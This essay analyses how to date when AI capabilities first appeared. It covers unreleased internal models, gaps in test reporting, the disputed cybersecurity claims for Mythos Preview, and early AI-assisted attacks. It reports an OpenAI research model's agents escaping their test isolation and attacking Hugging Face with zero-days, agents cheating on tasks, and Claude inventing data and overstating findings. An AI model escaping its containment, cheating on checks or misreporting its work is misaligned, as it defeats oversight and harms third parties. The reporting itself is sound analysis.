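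One example is the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes mainly to a model that OpenAI had trained for research and did not intend to release. During a hacking test, agents running on this model got out of their isolated environment. On 11 July they used two zero-days to steal credentials from Hugging Face's servers and run commands on them. That was 52 days before OpenAI said it believed GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The attack isn't equivalent to Astra's test results, because many agents pooled their work in July and Hugging Face's servers may have been easier targets. Even so, the public learned what the research model could do because it attacked another company. If the isolation had held, OpenAI might never have published anything about the model.

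Developers can also sell a weaker model than the one they use. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, one participant expected companies to keep their strongest models for themselves and sell customers cheaper models trained to imitate them. Outside testers would then measure the cheaper model. Only 20% of the participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to publicly release models capable of AI research. Some participants pointed to pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting.

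People who follow the industry disagree about how long the lag is now. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* says that the models behind the major AI products each spend months inside the company before release. Redwood Research says that OpenAI kept o1, its first "reasoning" model, secret for ten months, but that competition now pushes companies to release models fairly soon after they finish training and testing them. It concludes that staff no longer learn about new capabilities much earlier than outsiders do. That may well be true of models built for sale, but it is less convincing for research models like the one in the Hugging Face incident, which companies are under no competitive pressure to release.

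Regulation does not reliably close this gap. Kwon and Casper (2026) examined rules enacted or proposed in 2025 and found that some cover only external release, while others exempt research without clearly distinguishing it from everyday internal use.

### What test reports leave out

Many developers publish nothing on some of the most informative tests. For its 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute looked for human uplift trials at seven developers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI) and credited only Anthropic with one. It evidently did not count OpenAI's GPT-4 trial from January 2024, perhaps because the index focused on newer models. For the other developers, readers cannot tell whether a model gave novices no help, nobody ran a trial, or the company kept the results to itself.

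When developers publish a test, they often omit details that readers need to work out when an ability first appeared. McCaslin and colleagues found vague human baselines, and Epoch AI could not interpret the score in Anthropic's uplift trial without knowing the maximum possible score. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* also notes that for many models tested by outsiders before release, there is no public information about how long the testers had. An AI model compiled that list and a person checked only parts of it, so it is a rough guide.

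Suppose Aldermoor reported in its system card only that Larkspur "exploited a mail server", without the token budget or the version of the test. A rival whose model had failed with one million tokens could not tell whether Larkspur was better or had been given more tokens. And if Aldermoor left out the October failures, readers could not tell how recent the ability was.

Unpublished failures also make an ability look more reliable than it is. If 20 teams each give a model one attempt at a task it completes 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one team succeeds. If the teams publish only successes, readers may see one success and no failures, and mistake a rare result for a dependable skill.

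Some publications do include the failures. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 mathematics problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), which means it made progress on roughly 9% of them. In its account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI disclosed that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test involved. If a later model solves one of the 198, this record helps date the capability by showing that OpenAI's earlier models had not solved that task, although readers would still need to know how many attempts those earlier models made and with what budget.

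Differences in openness between companies distort the record as well. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases of AI agents misbehaving, such as by cheating on tasks. Of the 24 cases taken from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. A count of public incidents cannot show whether Anthropic's models misbehave more than others, because a developer that publishes nothing would appear to have no incidents. Companies shared two further cases only on condition of anonymity. Those cases show that the behavior had occurred by early 2026, but outsiders cannot tell which models were involved or when they were released.

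### Reasons to announce and reasons to keep quiet

A frightening announcement can bring a developer attention, customers who want protection, and rules that hurt its competitors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of seeking such rules when it published its espionage report. According to The Stack, he said Anthropic was scaring people with "dubious studies" so that regulation would wipe out open-source models. When the report alarmed a US senator, LeCun told him that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. Meta also had an interest in the argument, because it had built its AI strategy around openly available models. Neither company's interests show whether the report was accurate.

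The Stack also describes an earlier claim that went wrong. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of security, wrote that its Opus model could find complex security flaws with "trivial prompting". Sean Heelan, a security researcher, pointed out that the model seemed to have invented both the flaw and the fix. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience. Anyone who believed the post would have dated the capability to 2024 based on a flaw that apparently did not exist.

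Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. After the Medicare breach became public, the Australian government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and Information Age reports that the incident strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. In a 2024 open letter, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They also wrote that companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, and that they did not trust all of these companies to share it voluntarily (reproduced in Daring Fireball, *Open Letter From AI Researchers*, 2024).

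Secrecy also protects a company from liability and imitation. If a company publishes an incident, injured parties and prosecutors can use the disclosure as evidence. Rivals can learn from a published result that a goal is achievable, and they can train their own models on a released model's answers. The participant who expected companies to sell distilled versions also gave such training as a reason for keeping the strongest models private.

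Developers may also leave unwelcome findings on other subjects unpublished. According to Windows Central, sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. This is weak evidence about tests for dangerous capabilities, because the sources are anonymous and the research concerned economics.

These incentives need not cancel out. OpenAI chose to publicize its unreleased model's mathematics, whereas outside researchers exposed its agents' activity on the wiki. If that contrast is typical, abilities that make a company look impressive become public sooner than abilities that appear as accidents. Hacking can fall into either group, because a developer can advertise it as a service to people defending their systems or discover it months later in the logs of a test that went wrong. A forecaster should therefore ask how an ability became public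 before estimating how much earlier it may have existed.

### When withholding is justified

Some delays protect people, because announcing that a model has found a flaw in widely used software before it is fixed shows attackers where to look. OpenAI's policy for flaws it finds in other companies' products sets no strict deadline for publication. OpenAI publishes when the maker agrees, when there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, or when disclosure is essential to protect OpenAI, its users or the public. It may also publish if the maker does not respond. Under such a policy, the date when a developer claims that a capability has first appeared can depend on how quickly another company fixes its software.

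Publishing is harder in biology because there is often no flaw to fix. A working method for making a dangerous virus stays dangerous, so a developer may have good reason never to publish the test questions or the model's best answers.

Neither reason justifies hiding everything. Aldermoor could have announced in March that Larkspur had exploited a serious flaw in an unnamed program, along with the success rate and token budget, and named the mail server once the flaw was fixed. A biology report can give the number of questions, the baseline, the score and the test date without printing any of the questions. Even a bare announcement may tell attackers and rivals what is possible. That is some reason to hold back when nobody expected the capability, but little reason when several developers already test for it and describe it in their safety policies.

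Companies can also give governments information that they should not make public. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose disclosures about internal models in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. They weigh the benefits and risks of each, and intend the framework for both private reports to regulators and public documents. A private report would not correct the public date of a capability's first appearance, but officials would not have to rely on that date when planning.

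### What reaches outside evaluators

Developers can let independent evaluators see some material that the public cannot. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement helps readers judge whether the missing material matters. US Representative Casar still complained, in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had not released the logs he had asked for (Office of Representative Casar, 2026).

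This kind of access depends on employees who know what to show the visitors. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

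OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not give details.

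The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Wang said the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three said Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also said they feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much narrower access.

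Neither side has published enough to establish why OpenAI dismissed the employees. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since a company that lets evaluators see its unreleased models has to be able to control what information leaves the company. But employees who do not know what their colleagues were dismissed for have a reason to tell evaluators less than the rules allow.

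## Showcase demonstrations and attempts to repeat them

Anyone with a capable model can try to repeat a developer's published result. Security firms began doing this within two days of Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Their results seem to contradict one another, largely because the firms told their models different amounts about where to look.

### What Anthropic claimed

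Exploiting a flaw is usually harder than finding it, and Anthropic claimed a large improvement in both. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, write that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user told it to.

They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and used a one-paragraph prompt to ask the model to find a security flaw. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain one. Separate copies of the model then worked on different files, running the program to check suspected flaws, and a final copy screened out trivial reports.

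The main example was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. After working through hundreds of files over several hours, Mythos Preview produced an exploit that gives an outsider complete control of some servers. It had no help after the first request, whereas an outside firm had needed to guide the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that lets an outsider crash a machine. That search took about 1,000 runs and cost just under $20,000. The successful run cost less than $50, but the researchers point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

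The article also reports that Mythos Preview found remotely triggerable flaws in the Linux kernel but could not exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans. It built the initial working browser attacks alone, and staff then worked with it to make some of them more serious.

Outsiders could check very little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld the details and published only cryptographic hashes of some reports. It based its estimate of thousands of serious flaws on 198 reports reviewed by human experts, who agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that without the rate of false alarms in the unfiltered output, nobody can tell whether the showcased examples are representative. The objection is fair because Anthropic sorted the reports first and sent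 the experts those it considered most severe. It matters less for memory errors, which a standard tool can confirm automatically, than for logic errors, which have no such check.

### Two exploits or 181

In Anthropic's most quoted comparison, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview tried to exploit several flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs programs on web pages. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws earlier, and Mozilla, which makes the browser, had since fixed them. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more.

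*Section 3*, an unofficial summary of the cybersecurity tests in the model's system card, gives the same result as percentages: 72.4% of attempts achieved full success, and 84.0% achieved at least partial success. Both figures fit a total of 250 attempts. According to the summary, almost every successful run used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed them, full success fell to 4.4%, or about 11 attempts in 250, although 85.2% of attempts still achieved at least partial success. The figure of 181 therefore mostly measures how reliably Mythos Preview could exploit two unusually useful flaws.

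The target was also easier than a real browser. Both models attacked a test program that imitated part of Firefox but lacked its sandbox, the barrier that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. Anthropic says Mythos Preview got through browser sandboxes in other work, but the Firefox comparison didn't test this.

Which model was first depends on the success rate the claim requires. If the claim is that an AI model can exploit a browser flaw under these conditions at all, Opus 4.6 was first, or perhaps an older model that nobody tested as thoroughly. If it is that a model usually succeeds, Mythos Preview was first. If "several hundred" attempts means 400, Opus 4.6 succeeded 0.5% of the time. An attacker would then need 139 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. That is slow and expensive, but an attacker can practise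 on a private copy of the browser without being detected. Anthropic accurately described Opus 4.6's general success rate at building exploits as near 0%, but a reader could easily take that to mean the model lacked the ability.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, the set of 898 tasks that OpenAI's agents were later attempting when they broke into Hugging Face. With a two-hour limit and the main defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks, and the earlier model, Opus 4.6, did so in 15. The difference is about tenfold, compared with roughly ninetyfold in the Firefox counts.

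ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tests models on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome, with an important defence left on. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine with 21 of the flaws. No other model did this with any of the flaws using the same scaffold, though one did it with two flaws using a private scaffold. The case that Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed reliably is much stronger for this harder task. Anthropic ran the Claude models on both benchmarks itself, and ExploitBench's creators verified the results on their benchmark.

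### Repeating the discoveries with other models

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes a test by Stanislav Fort, whose company, AISLE, runs its own AI system for finding software flaws. Fort gave eight small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, the one function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) that contained the FreeBSD flaw. He told them what the function did and that its input came from the network, and asked them to assess its security. All eight found the flaw, including a model that costs $0.11 per million tokens. Only one fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

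Fort concluded that a good system for directing and checking models matters more than having the best model. He also said his tests did not show that open models could find and exploit such flaws on their own. The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, went further than Fort's conclusions, although the article notes that Mythos Preview may still be better at building exploits.

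A reader then tried one of the small models on the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort repeated this check with six models, three times each. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only one model was right every time. For the models that reported a flaw in both versions, the original success is weak evidence that they had understood the flaw.

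Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a test that gave the models less help. Vidoc chose the right file, but the model divided it into chunks, and a separate agent examined each one. Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Both models found another of Anthropic's examples, in a cryptography library, but only partly identified two more. Three runs is a small sample, since a model with a true success rate of 37% would succeed in all three one time in 20. Vidoc did not try to build the FreeBSD exploit.

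The security firm Semgrep got much weaker results. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models, again including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file and asked them to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight attempts per flaw. The models reported the right function as their main finding in only two of the 40 runs on the FreeBSD file and in one run on the OpenBSD file, where the explanation was incomplete. When Semgrep supplied only the function containing the FreeBSD flaw, the three closed models identified the problem in all 24 runs.

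| Tester | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | The whole program | Mythos Preview found and exploited it | Mythos Preview found it, in a search of about 1,000 runs |
| Semgrep | The right file | 2 of 40 runs | 1 of 40 runs, in part |
| Vidoc Security | The right file, which the model divided up | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs |
| Semgrep | The right function | 24 of 24 runs with closed models | Most runs, in part |
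| Fort | The right function and its context | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |

Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs and in none of Semgrep's eight whole-file runs. If the two setups had been equally good, a split that extreme would occur less than 1% of the time. The firms graded answers differently, but dividing up the file probably helped a lot. Semgrep's failures are therefore poor evidence that Opus 4.6 lacked the ability, and look more like the result of weak elicitation.

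None of these studies tested an older model on Mythos Preview's task, which was to search a whole program with a budget of about 1,000 runs. The three firms' conclusions also suit the products they sell. AISLE and Vidoc say the system around the model matters most, while Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, recommends using conventional scanning to pick out suspicious code before a model analyzes it.

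### Why a hint changes the task

Most of the work in searching a program is rejecting harmless code. Let π be the share of pieces of code that contain a serious flaw, s the chance that a model flags a flawed piece, and f the chance that it flags a harmless one. Then

share of alarms that are real = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

Suppose one piece of code in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and a model catches every flaw but also flags 5% of harmless pieces. Only about 2% of its alarms are then real, so someone has to check about 50 false alarms for each flaw. If a tester gives the model only the flawed piece, π, the share of pieces with a flaw, is 1, and every alarm is correct even if the model flags everything. In Fort's test of the repaired function, f, the false-alarm rate, was about two-thirds. That is probably higher than for ordinary code, because a function that recently had a flaw still looks suspicious.

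Fort replies that software can narrow the search. A scaffold can split a program into functions and give each one to a cheap model, so nobody needs to know in advance where the flaw is. This is a good argument if the system can also separate real flaws from false alarms at a reasonable cost. Building an exploit is one way to do that, since a working attack proves that the flaw is real. A model that is better at building exploits can therefore be more useful for finding flaws, even if it is no better at spotting suspicious code. Cloudflare tried Mythos Preview on its own software and found that other leading models identified a fair number of the same flaws but stopped before combining them into a working attack.

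In an earlier study, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues showed how much a hint can matter. They tested GPT-4 on 15 flaws that were already public. It exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the published description and one (7%) when it did not. The higher figure is relevant to attacks on computers that have not been patched, because criminals can read the description too. It does not show when AI became able to exploit zero-days, which have no published description.

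### One confirmed flaw in curl

Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he describes a scan of curl's 178,000 lines of code with Anthropic's model Mythos Preview. He never got direct access to the model; someone else ran the scan and sent him a report listing five "confirmed" security flaws. Curl's security team agreed with one, of low severity. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", but noted that he could speak for only one program.

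Other AI tools had also searched curl before Mythos Preview did. Over the previous eight to ten months, they had led to between 200 and 300 fixes, probably including a dozen or more for security flaws. Suppose a program has 20 flaws that AI can find, and three equally good tools in turn each find 60% of what is left. The first tool finds 12, the second about five and the third about two. The third looks much worse than the first only because it came last. Stenberg recognises this effect, saying that the early tools had easier bugs to find.

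The scan probably also missed some of curl's remaining flaws. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced an October release that would fix 22 security flaws, including curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. According to Stenberg, in *A UAF turned RCE*, an Anthropic employee reported the high-severity flaw in September after using OSS Scanner, the company's new service for checking open-source software. Some of the 22 may have entered the code after May, but probably not all. One scan is weak evidence of how many flaws a program has, or of how many the same model would find with more attempts.

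Later evidence also supports Stenberg's complaint about exaggerated labels. On 5 November, OSS Scanner reported 45 security flaws in curl. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong. The scanner had thus found 41 real problems but overstated how serious most of them were. Anthropic does not appear to say which model the service uses, and curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a security flaw. Even so, the number of security flaws in an announcement can fall ninefold once maintainers review them.

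Stenberg was not alone in suspecting other motives for the model's limited release. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding Mythos Preview back until it had enough computing power to serve customers. Anthropic may have had safety reasons as well, but the restriction alone is not evidence of how dangerous the model was.

### Better models or bigger budgets

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined public evidence from about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, into a single score. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. On that trend, a model with its score would have appeared around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

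Epoch AI also explains why some people thought the two models were equal. Several early comparisons used a weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and some used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. AISI, which tested both checkpoints, had called even the weaker one a step up from earlier models.

The evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded flaws of high or critical severity was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The May figure is about 3.6 times the old level. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for partners to search their software with its model, and OpenAI had a similar programme. In simplified form,

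flaws found = money spent on searching × flaws found per dollar

The May figure could mean that organisations spent 3.6 times as much with tools no better than before, or that they spent twice as much with tools 1.8 times as good. The totals alone don't show which is true, so Epoch AI leaves open how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It thinks the clearer advantages are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter, although curl's experience with OSS Scanner in November casts some doubt on the second.

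One of Anthropic's internal tests comes closer to a fair comparison. Carlini and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview once from each of about 7,000 starting points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did. The newer model therefore caused a little over twice as many crashes per run, a much smaller gain than in exploit-building. Not every crash is a security flaw. Fort also puts the price of Mythos Preview at several times that of Opus 4.6, so the gain per dollar could be zero or negative.

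Reports from users are mixed. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), the security company XBOW calls Mythos Preview extremely powerful for examining source code but less so for confirming that an exploit works. Security vendors told Axios that the models did best alongside experienced researchers, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they hack fully independently. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* compared 17 setups on one type of web flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user may see a particular record. Mythos ranked 15th by the share of known flaws it found. The ranking is only a rough guide, because Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method from the others and ran it in a product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once.

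The claim of a large advance in exploit-building has held up. Benchmarks built by university researchers and Cloudflare's experience both support it, and later models have repeated the result. In a later system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 do at least as well on its hacking tests as Mythos 5, which Epoch AI considers modestly better than Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had also broken out of a browser's sandbox by late August. A forecaster can reasonably date reliable exploit-building to April 2026 at the latest, and occasional success to February. Flaw-finding can't be dated in the same way, because AI tools had been finding serious flaws in well-tested software since at least 2025, and nobody has published a comparison of old and new models searching the same code on the same budget.

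### A disputed discovery in biology

A dispute in the autumn of 2026 raised similar questions about a scientific first. In September, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, gave CNN a different account in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). He called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude while using it. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

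Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026). If so, the Copenhagen work could not have reached the agents through either route, and the two groups may have found the same enzymes independently. That happens often in science, especially when both groups search the same public databases.

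The Copenhagen team may well have found the enzymes first, but Claude showed the same ability if it rediscovered their unpublished result independently. The amount of human guidance matters more for dating the capability than who found the enzymes first. If Anthropic's biologists told the agents which families of enzymes to examine, they narrowed the search much as Fort did when he picked out a single function. If they asked only for something new and interesting, the agents did far more of the searching themselves. Anthropic's instructions to the agents, and a record of what its staff did during and after the 21 hours, would help show how much guidance the agents had.

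## Reports of first use by attackers

Criminals and spies do not publish the instructions they give an AI system, so investigators have to work out what the system did in a real attack from the traces it left.

Different investigators see different evidence of an attack. An antivirus company sees malicious files. A firm hired by the victim after a break-in sees network logs, which record commands but usually not whether a person, an ordinary script or an AI model issued them. An AI developer sees the accounts on its own service, including prompts and answers, but not what the attackers do with other tools. All of them have to infer some of what they can't see, such as how much of the work the AI did and who was directing it.

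Three announcements of a first, from three kinds of investigator, show how much this matters.

| | PromptLock | Espionage campaign | Criminals' zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced by | ESET, August 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 | Google, May 2026 |
| Observed | A program containing prompts and the name of an AI model | Attackers' requests to Claude, and its answers | An exploit script and the flaw it used |
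| Inferred | What the program was for | AI's share of the work, and who the attackers were | That AI helped write the script and find the flaw |
| Who could check | Other security firms | Anthropic, and partly its partners and the victims | Google, and partly the software's maker and an outside expert |
| Corrected later | The authors were academics | The speed of the requests | Nothing announced |

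### PromptLock

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In late August 2025, the security firm ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Anton Cherepanov, a researcher at the firm, had noticed it among new uploads to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files with many antivirus engines.

In an interview that ESET published, Cherepanov explained that he could tell AI was involved because the program contained fixed prompts and the name of the model meant to answer them, gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When the program runs, the model writes short scripts that search for files, copy them and encrypt them.

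The file did not show who had written it or why. ESET knew only that someone in the United States had uploaded it, according to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*. Md Raz and colleagues at New York University (NYU) had written the prototype and uploaded it during final testing. They had not clearly marked it as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says ESET learned of the mix-up two days after its announcement. ESET updated its post on 3 September.

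ESET's original post stated that nobody had seen PromptLock in a real attack and that it was probably a proof of concept or an unfinished program. iTnews nevertheless wrote that ESET had taken it for the work of malicious actors. Raz told CyberScoop that the story spread so widely because people described the program as "in the wild", meaning that criminals were using it.

In its update, ESET kept the claim that the samples were "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware". That is defensible if the term describes how a program works, because PromptLock encrypts files with code that an AI model writes as it runs, regardless of who made the program. The NYU team had little reason to object, since its paper *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) claims the first research prototype of this kind. But people worry about ransomware because criminals use it, and PromptLock is not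 evidence that any criminal had used AI in this way.

The samples help to date the technical ability. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, so the samples cannot have existed in that form more than about three weeks before ESET's announcement. Malware that uses a model to generate its code turned out to be much older. The Hacker News (2025) reported in September that researchers at the security firm SentinelOne had found MalTerminal, a program that uses GPT-4 to generate ransomware or code for controlling a computer remotely. It contained the address of an OpenAI service deprecated in early November 2023, so the researchers concluded that it was probably written before then.

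MalTerminal therefore appears to predate PromptLock by about 21 months. The date is only probable, because a deprecated service can keep working for a while and programmers often copy old examples. In *LABScon25 Replay*, Delamotte describes how the SentinelOne team found MalTerminal. Over a year, they searched VirusTotal's archive and found more than 7,000 samples containing keys to AI services. The evidence had already been available, but nobody had searched for it. MalTerminal may also have been a demonstration, since the researchers found no sign that anyone had used it in an attack.

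Meanwhile, criminals were using ordinary commercial AI for extortion. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* points to a case that Anthropic reported in August 2025, in which an attacker used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into networks, choose data to steal and write ransom notes. The attacker hit at least 17 organisations and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic later said that people had remained closely involved in directing those intrusions, which it had identified in June. This case is much better evidence than PromptLock of when AI began to help extortionists.

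### Anthropic's espionage report

Anthropic made a larger claim in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes what it believed was the first documented large-scale cyberattack that AI had carried out largely without human intervention. The company announced this about two months after detecting the activity. The attackers, a group that Anthropic believes the Chinese government sponsors, built a framework around Claude Code and directed it at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

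Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company could read the attackers' requests, but it inferred the percentage from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. The day after publication, it corrected the peak speed in its summary from thousands of requests per second to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The first figure was too high by a factor of perhaps a thousand. Several requests a second is still faster than anyone can type, so the correction doesn't change the main conclusion. But the speed shows only that software was sending the requests, and it is weak evidence of how much judgement the AI exercised between them.

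The percentage also depends on what counts as work. Measured in the hours a skilled person would need,

AI's share = AI's work / (AI's work + human work Anthropic counted + human work it did not count)

Suppose Claude did 900 hours' worth of work and people spent 100 hours supervising it, making Claude's share 90%. If people had also spent 400 hours building the framework, Claude's share would fall to 64%. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it. Anthropic also acknowledges that it could see only the attackers' use of Claude, so it would have missed any work they did by hand or with another company's model.

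Human operators kept control of the main decisions. Anthropic's summary estimates four to six such decisions in each campaign, including whether to move from scouting a network to attacking it. In one of the full report's two worked examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the review took five to 20 minutes. The reviewer's share of the time was at most about 14%, which fits Anthropic's estimate, although a short review can decide whether the results of Claude's work are used.

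That review was necessary because Claude was unreliable. It often overstated its findings, sometimes invented data, such as login details that did not work, and presented public information as a secret discovery. Four days after the announcement, Toby Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, suggested that this may explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded (*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, 2025). He may be right, but the success rate is hard to interpret. If "a handful" means five, the attackers got into one target in six, and nobody has published how often the same group succeeds without AI. CyberScoop's article opens by describing all 30 organisations as breached, which makes the campaign look about six times as successful.

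Murray's main criticism is that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or the digital fingerprints of their tools. Reports on an intrusion usually list these, and other organisations can search their own records for matches to find out whether the same attackers have targeted them too. ESET had published fingerprints of the PromptLock files, so any security firm could examine the same samples. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs that have information-sharing agreements with it. That helps some defenders, but other readers still have to take the account on trust.

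Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, added that the techniques in the report were standard and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic agrees that the attackers relied mostly on common open-source tools. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave the company credit for disclosing the campaign but asked which tasks AI had sped up compared with existing software. This is the baseline problem again, since ordinary scripts have automated parts of hacking for decades. A high share of automated work is a first only if AI did things that those scripts could not.

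Some experts doubted that attackers could get so much out of Claude. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that they could make AI models "jump through hoops that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. The human checkpoints may explain how the attackers managed it. As with the 32-step attack on a simulated network, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time would almost never finish alone. If a person checks the work every six steps, the model completes each stretch about 53% of the time. The person can have it repeat the stretches that fail, so an unreliable model can still do most of the steps.

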